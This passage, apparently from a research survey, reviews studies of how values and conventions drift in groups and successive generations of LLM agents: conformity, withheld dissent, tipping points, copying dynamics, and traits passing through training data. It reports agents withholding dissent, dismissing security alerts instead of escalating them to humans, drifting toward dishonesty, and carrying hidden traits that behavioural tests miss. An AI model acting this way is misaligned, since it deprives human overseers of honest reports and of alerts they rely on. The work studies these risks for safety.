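A single peer can sway an agent even when the agent sees its own earlier answer. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed agents their earlier answer alongside one peer's opposing answer and explanation. The tasks were judging sentiment, spotting sarcasm and answering common-sense questions. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the largest possible shift), most pairings of models scored above 0.5. Gemma 3 27B was the most easily swayed, scoring 0.78 to 0.89, although it had almost always given the same answer when asked ten times alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.28 on sarcasm. Some agents instead became surer of their original answer after reading the peer's objection.

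Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, controlled how much weight agents gave their own verdicts. Groups of seven judged whether news claims were true. Each agent saw its own last verdict and its neighbours' verdicts and reasons, and gave a new verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. A formula then combined the verdicts, giving the agent's own a weight of α and each neighbour's a weight of 1 − α, multiplied by their confidence. If everyone is equally confident and α = 0.75, an agent's own verdict counts as much as three neighbours', so an agent with six neighbours changes its verdict only when at least five disagree.

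That value usually worked best. With GPT-4o and every agent connected to all the others, accuracy was 74% at α = 0, 85% at α = 0.75 and 80% at α = 1. A single GPT-4o agent scored 70%. More connections and less self-reliance also produced more high-confidence errors. This suggests that agents can benefit from listening to each other without following every majority.

However, the weight α only partly measures an agent's independence. At α = 1 the formula ignores the neighbours, yet the GPT-4o groups that reached agreement did so in about three rounds. Some agents must have changed their verdicts because they had read their neighbours' reasons. Limiting peers' influence in a voting formula will not limit how their messages affect an agent's own verdict.

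If each agent repeats its last answer half of the time and follows the S-curve otherwise, every expected change in m is half as large, but the resting points and the boundary stay where they were. The group therefore moves more slowly both into a bad position and out of it. A record of an agent's original values would work more like an anchor, because it would still favour those values after the agent had switched.

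### Reasons and withheld dissent

Agents that exchange reasons still tend to follow the majority, but the exchange can favour the right side. In El, Paeng and colleagues' *Physics of Agents* (2026), groups of 32 agents with different expertise or personalities sent each other short arguments for eight rounds, over a mix of friendly and unfriendly connections. A rule modelled on magnets, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections, predicted the agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86%. It worked about as well for a mixed group of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

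On mathematics problems, groups that started with a wrong majority switched to the correct answer more often than the reverse, because agents with the correct answer had more influence on their friendly neighbours. On political statements, three of the four main models drifted to the political right. Value questions are probably more like the political statements, since agents can't check an answer about what to prioritise the way they can check a mathematical one. Arguments may then strengthen the models' shared leaning without making the outcome any sounder.

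Reasons also help only if agents voice them. In Bellina and colleagues' experiments, most models conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see their answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when such silence prevents a group from correcting itself. Let c be the probability that an agent states the majority's answer although it privately disagrees, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer privately as well. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. A small correct minority grows if

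(1 − c)γ > ca, or c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, a group can recover from a wrong majority only if agents withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. Above that threshold, the group has two stable states, and its starting point determines which one it reaches, as in the simpler experiments.

Mansuri and colleagues measured these rates in groups whose members each held some of the clues to a problem. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. With reasoning on, agents' private answers moved to the majority's side more often, and turning it off in the same models helped groups recover. De Marzo and colleagues' results come from agents with little or no reasoning, so they may understate how firmly some groups lock in a position.

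The private answers matter for value drift because they show that an agent that goes along with the group in public can also change its answer in private. The researchers collected them during the discussion, so they don't show whether the change would last. But if an agent with persistent memory saved its new answer as its own view, hiding its peers' opinions would no longer be enough to restore the old one.

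## Shared conventions, group size and committed minorities

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups gained nothing by agreeing. Working agents often benefit from agreement, for example when two of them exchange files and need the same format. Once everyone shares a convention, any agent that departs from it alone loses that benefit. This discourages drift, although a large enough group of committed agents can still overturn the convention.

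### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the naming game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classic form, in which simple programs meet in random pairs and each keeps a list of words. One program sends the other a word. If the receiver already has it, both delete every other word from their lists. If not, the receiver adds it. No program has information about the whole group, yet they all end up with the same word. The total number of meetings required is proportional to N^(3/2) for a group of N programs, so each program needs about twice as many meetings in a group four times as large.

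Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, adapted the game for language models. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random and asks each to choose a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent is told to maximise its score and sees the results of its own last five meetings. The prompt doesn't mention a wider group, so no agent is trying to bring about general agreement.

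The payoffs show why a shared name is hard to leave. Suppose a share q of an agent's possible partners use name A and the rest use B. The agent's average score per meeting is

with A: 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50

with B: 100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q

so A is better by 300q − 150 points. When everyone else uses A, an agent that switches to B loses 50 points instead of gaining 100, a difference of 150. The penalty is automatic, and no agent has to decide to impose it. The advantage of A disappears when only half of the partners use it, and below that the same payoffs penalise agents that stay with A. A convention therefore works against independent drift but not against shared drift.

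### Do the agents really negotiate?

Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten letters as the possible names. Groups on all four models settled on a shared letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by round 15. A round is long enough for every agent to play at least once on average. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds.

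Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that such games may have appeared in the models' training data. They showed the prompt to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as a good strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, replied that this knowledge doesn't determine which of ten equivalent letters an agent should choose. The models also interpreted the prompt as a two-player game. If each agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

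The reply is convincing about which letter wins, but agents can also agree because they liked the same name from the start. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on twelve small open models, and ten of them usually formed conventions. In five of those, the agents matched from the first meeting, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, groups on these five models took 75 to 129 meetings to agree, up from 50, the fastest the test could detect. They still settled on the same name, so a shared preference accounted for much of the agreement. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning, which rules out list order as an explanation for their results but not a shared preference for certain letters.

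### A bias that fresh agents don't show

In Ashery and colleagues' groups, some letters became the shared convention far more often than others, and which letters did so varied by model. This happened even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters when they chose with an empty memory.

A simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, shows where the bias came from. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is consistent with no preference, and 56.3% of the time by their third. The increase came from how they reacted to failure. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match their partner both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. Agents that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45%. These reactions slightly raised the number of agents using M, which made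 M more likely to succeed the next time.

"Unbiased" here means only that an agent without a history has no favourite. The model already had a bias, which appeared once agents had a history to react to. In a working group, this bias would push the agents in the same direction, and an operator who tested only agents without a history would miss it.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how this bias depends on the number of agents. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in a pair, given every possible memory of up to five meetings, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of very different sizes. The eleven word pairs carried social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Interaction sometimes amplified or reversed a preference that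 single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none.

A single GPT-4o agent with an empty memory had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of agents developed one. Groups settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% (to three significant figures) with 1,000.

Larger groups are more predictable because random differences between agents mostly cancel out, as they do in averaging. If ten agents with no preference each pick one of two words, the share choosing either word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points, and that early lead can decide which word the group adopts. With 1,000 agents the typical difference is 1.6 points, so even a slight bias in how agents react to their histories will usually decide the outcome.

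A test on a small group can therefore miss the problem. In ten groups of ten GPT-4o agents, "African" would win about seven times, but even without bias it would win at least seven times in about one of every six such tests. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse the bias. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Baronchelli recommends testing across a range of group sizes for this reason, according to Quadir's account of the study for City St George's, University of London.

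Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, but they stress that the bias is internal to the coordination task. It is a gap between what agents choose alone and what the group settles on, and doesn't directly correspond to a departure from human values. They also don't claim that one word would be a better outcome than another.

If a large group starts without a convention and reaches agreement, it always settles on the favoured word. For some word pairs, though, the other word is also stable once everyone uses it, much like the metastable states in majority-following groups. An operator who wants a large group to keep a convention that its model slightly disfavours would therefore have to establish it at the start.

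### How large a minority can overturn a convention

The best-known measurement comes from people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 volunteers into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Randomly paired members each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a new one.

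In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round. Converts eventually went back to the old name, so mutual dependence held the convention steady. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other members switched. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one comparison, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

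A committed minority can change a group's convention because each member judges the group from a small sample. Suppose every agent in a large group remembers its last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group is committed to a new name, the group settles into a state where about one in eighteen of the others uses it at any moment, because at least three of their last five partners happened to use it. If 20% are committed, the agents that switch by chance cause further switches until the new name takes over. The tipping point in this example is about 16.5%. Longer memories raise it. In a similar model by Centola and colleagues, where agents remember twelve meetings to match the study's volunteers, the tipping point is 24.3% for large groups.

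Language models gave a much wider range. In Ashery and colleagues' two-letter games, the smallest committed group that overturned a convention was 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, with Llama 3 70B. The largest was 67%, a majority, with Llama 2 70B. The threshold was much higher when the group had settled on the letter that the model favoured. Llama 3.1 groups that had settled on the other letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

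Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none fell in the human range of 21 to 25%. Two models tipped at 20%, just below that range, and five needed at least 30%. The estimates are coarse because each is the smallest tested minority that succeeded. Still, the human range isn't a safe guide for agents, and Centola and colleagues didn't expect it to hold everywhere even for people.

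Conventions also depend on which agents interact with each other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed simulated agents in networks where most had only a few partners. For most models, a smaller minority could overturn a convention in these networks than in a group where everyone meets everyone. But Llama 3.1's favoured conventions became harder to overturn. Sparse networks also slowed agreement for three of the four models, and occasionally changed which word became the convention. Most laboratory experiments let agents mix freely, so they may overstate how stable conventions would be in a working system.

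A convention's stability also depends on the available alternatives. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that a convention that withstands one rival may give way to another. Testing a convention against a single rival therefore can't establish that it is secure. The presence of a third option can also weaken or strengthen the existing convention. They also found that a group can sometimes reach a new convention through an intermediate one when direct competition would fail, and an operator might use such a route to move a group out of a bad convention. Intermediate routes rarely reduce the total pressure needed, and under 10% of those with a single intermediate step do so.

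### Forecasting how far a group will move

Since thresholds vary so much, an operator would want to estimate a group's resistance before it comes under pressure. This appears possible with people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments from 2021 in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

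Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried this with groups of agents that decided whether to pass security alerts to a human or dismiss them. As in the naming game, agents earned points for matching their partners. The researchers used a group's ordinary behaviour to estimate how an agent's decisions depended on its recent partners' decisions. They then forecast how often the agents would dismiss a borderline alert once a committed minority pushed for dismissal. The forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual rate for three sizes of minority.

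Observing the group was important, because a forecast based on showing invented histories to a single agent overestimated the undisturbed group's dismissal rate by 18 points. Tests of single agents can therefore mislead even when they include a history. The successful forecasts predict the group's average behaviour but not the moment of capture, which Magistrali and Shani define as at least three quarters of the remaining agents choosing dismissal for three rounds in a row.

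Once the committed agents left or the researchers replaced them, the average moved back towards its old level, even after thirty rounds of pressure, though some groups crossed the capture threshold again for a time. De Marzo and colleagues' Gemma groups, by contrast, stayed switched. The fitted equations give the alert groups only one stable state, but the uncertainty is large enough to allow a second. All the groups in this study ran on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, because the other models the researchers screened varied too little in their responses to test the method.

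### From arbitrary words to values

Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as a choice between equivalent actions. Values are rarely equivalent to the agent that holds them, and this changes the arithmetic. Suppose an agent has its own reasons to prefer A, worth v points per meeting. A is then better by 300q − 150 + v, so the agent stays with A until the share of partners using it falls below

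q = 1/2 − v/300

An agent with v = 60 keeps using A until fewer than 30% of its partners do. With v above 150, it never switches. A value held for good reasons is therefore harder to overturn than a word. But strong preferences also limit how well mutual dependence can restrain drift, because an agent that has drifted far enough to prefer B by more than 150 points will use B even when nobody else does.

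The alert experiments support the first half of this. When an explicit policy forbade dismissing an alert with missing records, agents working alone followed it almost perfectly, and in groups, committed agents swayed the others far less than on the borderline alert. Results about arbitrary words probably apply best to value questions where a model has only weak reasons either way, such as how much caution a doubtful case deserves.

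Even when a convention holds, it controls what agents do but not necessarily what they prioritise. An agent may use the group's word only to avoid the consequences of a mismatch. If its preferences have drifted, the drift could show as soon as it works alone or joins another group.

Anagnou and Salge (2026) note in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that the experimenter makes mismatches matter in the naming game by awarding points and telling agents to maximise them. Such experiments show that language models can sustain a convention when they have something at stake, but they don't show what the models treat as being at stake without those instructions. For example, a purchasing agent told to get a good deal may also try to be helpful to the supplier's agent, though nobody scores it on either. Agents can form conventions without an experimenter's points, as those on the July 2026 message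 board did, but those were conventions for working together, not shared values.

Some stakes cause drift instead of preventing it. Anagnou and Salge give the example of high-frequency trading, where each firm profits by reacting faster than its rivals. Firms cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a new cable, then to 8.5 with microwave links. As each firm responded to the others, they all kept getting faster, with no stable stopping point short of the physical limit.

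Honesty has a similar problem. Two agents that use different words in the naming game both lose, but an agent that lies to an honest partner may gain. The game's payoffs therefore don't protect honesty, and agents that drift towards lying could outperform their peers. Anagnou and Salge point to a remedy from research on human norms, where sanctions can turn a situation that rewards cheating into one that rewards conforming. Honesty could then be as stable as a shared word, provided that agents detect lies and punish them enough to outweigh the liar's gain.

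## Copying from one generation of agents to the next

A convention or a value can outlast the agents that first held it, but only if their successors pick it up. Operators often replace agents, and the new ones may inherit a prompt, a memory file, notes or training data from the old ones. The copies that read notes from overworked agents came to share their attitudes after a single generation, and small changes can add up over many generations.

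Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how ideas and habits change as people learn them from each other, distinguish three processes in their models. In random copying, a new agent is equally likely to copy any of the older ones. In biased copying, it favours some values, perhaps because they are common or fit what it already believes. In selection, some agents leave more successors than others, for instance because operators reuse the prompts of the best performers. Each process can change a population's values even if no agent changes its own.

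### Random copying

*Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman borrowed the standard model of random copying from genetics. Every generation has N agents, and each new agent copies one agent picked at random from the generation before. By chance, some agents have several successors and others have none, so variants disappear until only one is left.

A variant is neutral if it doesn't affect how many successors an agent has. Every agent is then equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population, so a neutral variant that starts in one of N agents takes over with probability 1/N, and one that starts in a share p of the agents takes over with probability p.

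Variety disappears at a steady rate. Let H be the probability that two agents hold different variants. Two new agents have copied the same older agent with probability 1/N, in which case they match, so on average

H(t+1) = (1 − 1/N) H(t)

With 100 agents, variety falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With ten agents, it halves in fewer than seven.

Random copying neither slows drift nor adds to it on average. If 10% of a population has drifted, the expected share stays at 10%. But each population eventually becomes uniform. About nine in ten such populations lose the drifted value, and about one in ten adopt it completely.

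In this model, large and small populations drift at the same rate. Suppose each act of copying introduces a new neutral mistake with probability μ. A population of N agents makes Nμ mistakes per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over, so mistakes that will take over arise at a rate of μ however many agents there are. Extra agents only make each takeover slower and keep alternatives in circulation for longer. Under averaging, by contrast, adding agents does reduce independent drift.

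The number of agents can also overstate how well a population keeps its variety. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, use the formula

effective size = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of successors per agent. If 100 new agents all copy from five older ones, picked afresh in each generation, the effective size is five and variety halves in about three generations. A company whose staff build every new agent from a handful of popular prompts would be in this position.

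Small groups therefore lose variety fastest, but close connections don't necessarily speed up the loss. Deffner and colleagues found that the density of connections in random networks did not affect the effective size. The effective size tended to be lower in networks with a few very well-connected members, because those members had far more successors than the rest. Even a little exchange between separate groups kept variety high.

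### Conformist copying

In models of cultural evolution, copying is conformist only if agents adopt the more common variant at a rate higher than its share among their predecessors. If 60% of predecessors hold a variant and an agent adopts it 60% of the time, the agent is copying at random.

The standard model comes from Boyd and Richerson, and Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extend it to more than two variants. In its simplest form, each new agent looks at three older agents. If all three agree, it copies them. If two hold variant A and one holds B, it adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity. At D = 0 it copies at random, and at D = 1 it always follows the majority. When there are only two variants, the share p that holds A becomes

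p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D = 0.3 and p = 0.7, the next share is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.725. After ten generations it is about 0.95.

The same rule removes rare variants, including useful ones. If 5% of agents hold a correction, 3.7% hold it in the next generation and 1% after five generations. If one agent discovers that the group's usual procedure is unsafe, conformist successors will probably lose the discovery unless something other than popularity favours it.

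Conformist copying can still strongly limit drift. Suppose agents start with the intended value, but in each generation 1% of the copies that should carry it carry a drifted value instead. With random copying, 63% of the population has drifted after 100 generations. With conformist copying at D = 0.3, the drifted share settles at about 4%, because conformity removes mistakes as fast as they appear. But if more than about 3.6% of copies go wrong, mistakes build up until the drifted value is in the majority, and conformity then speeds its spread. The protection from majority-following within one generation also fails abruptly.

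Denton and colleagues proved that under purely conformist copying, the most common variant takes over and the others disappear, even if it starts without a majority. For example, if 40% of agents share a bad habit and the rest are evenly split between two good ones, the bad habit displaces both.

### What a chain of learners converges on

An agent that inherits notes usually has to infer the values behind them, and its conclusion depends partly on what it already found plausible. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out the effect of these prior expectations when each learner teaches the next. They were studying language change, but the mathematics applies to anything learners infer from examples.

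Each learner sees some data d and considers hypotheses h about what produced them. Its prior, P(h), is how probable it considers each hypothesis before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, then produces new data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that after enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner taught.

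Suppose an agent's values are either careful or hasty, and the model's prior is 20% careful and 80% hasty. Each agent leaves a note that gives the right impression of its values 90% of the time. If the first agent is careful, the next has a 63% chance of being careful. By the fifth successor, that chance has fallen to 23%, close to the prior. More reliable notes only delay this decline. If they give the right impression 99% of the time, the chance takes 50 generations to fall to about 23%.

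This is shared drift, because every learner has the same prior and so shifts the chain in the same direction. An operator who ran 100 separate chains on one model would find that about 80 ended with a hasty agent, whatever the first agents were like, so comparing the chains would not reveal the original value. Agents in the opinion experiments were similarly drawn to a fixed position, but here the pull acts through how each new agent interprets what it inherits.

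The theorem assumes that all learners interpret and produce data in the same way, and that each learns only from the one before it. It also assumes that the chain can leave any hypothesis it enters. If the chain can get stuck in more than one, the outcome can depend on where it started.

Learners must also sample a value from their beliefs instead of always choosing the most probable one. In the example with 90% reliable notes, agents that always choose the most probable value believe whatever the note says, and the chain ends up careful half of the time instead of 20%. If the prior for careful is only 5%, they never believe a careful note, and the careful value disappears at the first step. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a language model samples or always picks the most probable answer.

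The assumption that matters most in practice is that learners see only their predecessor's output. An agent that can also read the original instructions has a source that doesn't degrade. Even occasional access limits drift. In the random-copying example where 1% of copies go wrong, if one new agent in ten copies the original instructions instead of an older agent, the drifted share levels off at about 8% instead of rising towards 100%.

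### Chains of people and of language models

Experiments with people support the theory. Kalish (2007) had each participant learn a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's responses, and over successive participants the responses converged on the learners' shared biases. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same method to identify language models' prior assumptions, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

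Language models also change a text systematically when they pass it down a chain. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as each model received one, produced its own version and passed that on. The chains moved towards particular levels of these properties, called attractors. The attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, and they depended on the model, its instructions and the starting text. The influence of the starting text departs from the theorem, which predicts that the start eventually stops mattering, though this may take more steps than an experiment allows.

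*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) passed a story along a chain of 50 agents and found that it changed in bursts separated by stable periods. The word "magic" stayed in the story almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within the first few generations. An operator who checked only a stable period could wrongly conclude that the chain was copying faithfully.

Some features of a text survived in these chains and others didn't, which shows that repeated rewriting changes a text in a particular direction. The same could happen to an inherited prompt or memory file, but these agents were relaying stories and messages, not their own priorities.

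### Cooperation across ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which agents inherited strategies from the most successful members of the previous generation. Twelve agents each started with ten units of a resource. In every round they met in random pairs, and one agent could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own.

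Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little on Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined on GPT-4o. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to start by donating 20% of its resources, while one in the tenth planned to start with 6%. Cooperation declined in all five GPT-4o runs and failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in those two Claude runs, and between 50% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity for cooperation to develop, but five runs are too few to establish one.

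The models may have differed because each rewrote strategies towards its own preferred level of generosity, as iterated learning predicts, rather than because of selection. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The agents also had instructions to maximise their own resources, so a change in donations could reflect a new belief about which strategies earn the most resources rather than a new value.

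Results for newer models are mixed. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated game in which cheating an honest partner brings a short-term gain. Software copied the successful strategies without rewriting them, so the experiment tested selection alone. From an even mix of strategies, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations, with up to 70% of runs ending in full cooperation. GPT-4o's poor result therefore did not carry over to its successor, although the two models were tested in different games.

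But cooperation was fragile. When 10% of moves went wrong at random, that 70% fell to 42%. When two thirds of the agents also started out aggressive, aggression took over in 52 to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar also points to a conflicting result from larger populations, where newer models made outcomes worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments of this kind, with agents using either "collective" or "selfish" strategies. The results could differ because of the number of agents or how successful strategies spread.

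### Separating rewriting from selection

An experiment needs a control group without selection to separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. Agents paid a fine for wrong answers in one market, while in another they paid for every token they produced but not for mistakes. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, with prompts rewritten from those of the five most profitable agents. In the control group, the software replaced two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

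| Condition | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 6.7 |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 1.3 |

Rewriting without selection may have improved accuracy, though the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy in the market that charged per token, which ended far below the control group. Selection there favoured short answers, and this model gets more arithmetic wrong when it writes less. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

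No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so none decided to trade accuracy for profit. A population can therefore lose a trait that isn't itself selected against, if it tends to occur with one that is. The same could happen to honesty or caution if they make agents slower. Selection also removed variety much faster than random copying did. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, all the final agents descended from one founder, leaving the population few alternatives from which to recover.

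### Traits that pass through training data

Agents can also inherit traits when developers train a new model on text that an older one produced. Filtering this text may not remove an unwanted trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment in which a "teacher" model, instructed to love cats, continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats as well. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

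Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had them produce number sequences, and discarded any output that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and had it produce numbers for the next copy. The original model never mentioned owls when answering questions about animals. The first teachers mentioned them in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%.

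The preference also lasted longer inside the models than in their answers. The researchers measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers. By the tenth generation, more than half of the teachers' shift remained at one of the tracked layers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the internal shift remained. Adding this shift to an untrained copy made that copy mention owls. Someone who tests only behaviour could therefore conclude that an inherited trait has gone when it is only dormant.

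The slow decline is roughly what iterated learning would predict, since every generation starts from a model with no particular liking for owls. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would disappear completely. Vo and colleagues studied only one trait, a harmless one, and chose their chains partly because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. They started every model from the same weights and trained it with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappeared in its experiments when training adjusted all the weights.

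Training on numbers isn't the only way traits pass between models. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained students on a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text. This raised the students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the other model only scored the student's answers. The student never saw text from that model but still acquired some of its traits. Checking the content of training data is therefore not enough to stop drift from spreading between related models.

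### When retraining strengthens a trait

Passing a trait on repeatedly could also make it stronger. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism. They trained a model to show a trait, used its outputs to train a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated the process.

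The traits mostly held steady or faded when models trained on documents that their predecessors had written. They grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. This growth was hard to reproduce and usually made the writing less coherent. In one case, the model ended up producing little except lucky emojis. With enough training data, a mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing stronger. Models can therefore pass on traits faithfully, but this preserves bad traits as well as good ones.

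Preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others, gave a different result. Each model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and training continued from the predecessor's weights. Traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings, often with little loss of coherence, as each cycle moved the model further from the original. This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

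Developers can also choose which outputs go into the next round of training. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained models on their predecessors' text for ten generations. Without a filter, the rarest types of sentence construction kept only 32% of their variety, compared with 88% for the most common. Keeping the 70% of passages most useful for tasks such as answering questions preserved a consistent link between sentence form and meaning, while keeping a random 70% did not. The study examined language rather than values, but rare exceptions to a rule could be similarly vulnerable, and a filter can protect them only if it tests for them.

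More selection by people doesn't guarantee better values either. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) analyses models that train on each other's outputs, and finds that stronger curation can fail to bring a model closer to human preferences, because the other models also influence it. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) studied a single model whose owner and users both filter its training data. They proved that no filtering scheme of the standard type they analysed can simultaneously preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point.

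## Needing trading partners: when exclusion keeps values in place

Selection can remove a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage, even if no agent decides to give it up. Other agents might prevent this by refusing to deal with any agent that drops the value. If an agent needs partners to produce anything, their refusal leaves it without the resources to grow, so it will have few successors. Norm enforcement means refusing to deal with agents that break a rule or fail to enforce it.

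*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea. It combines a mathematical model with a simulation in which language models run farms that must trade with each other. The value in question is generosity towards humans, which brings the farms no benefit and slows their growth.

### The farming game

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each round, the software pairs every barley farm with a hops farm, and the two can make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion. At the end of the round, some farms close. Existing farms win the vacant places with odds proportional to what they invested, and each new farm inherits the rules of the farm that won its place.

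Generous farms therefore have fewer successors. If most farms give away half their beer and a few give nothing, each selfish farm invests twice as much as a generous one. The ratio of selfish to generous farms then doubles each time the whole population turns over. If one farm in 100 were selfish at the start, selfish farms would be in the majority after seven turnovers.

In the simulation, each farm has a written constitution, which the language model reads before every decision. Farms also learn about a partner's constitution before they agree to trade. Chassang compares four starting constitutions:

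- **Altruist:** return at least 50% of the beer to humans.
- **Enforcer:** do the same, and reject partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcer:** also reject partners that have no rule about whom they trade with, or that don't require their own partners to be selective, "including a rule like this one".
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** follow the norm enforcer's rules when giving is common, and relax them when it is not.

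All four also tell the farm to avoid rotten seeds, which produce nothing.

### Why a finite chain of rules unravels

Under the enforcer's constitution, no farm checks whether its partners enforce the rule. A further rule could require farms to reject partners that trade with non-givers, but then no farm would check whether its partners follow that rule. Adding more rules would leave the same problem with the last one.

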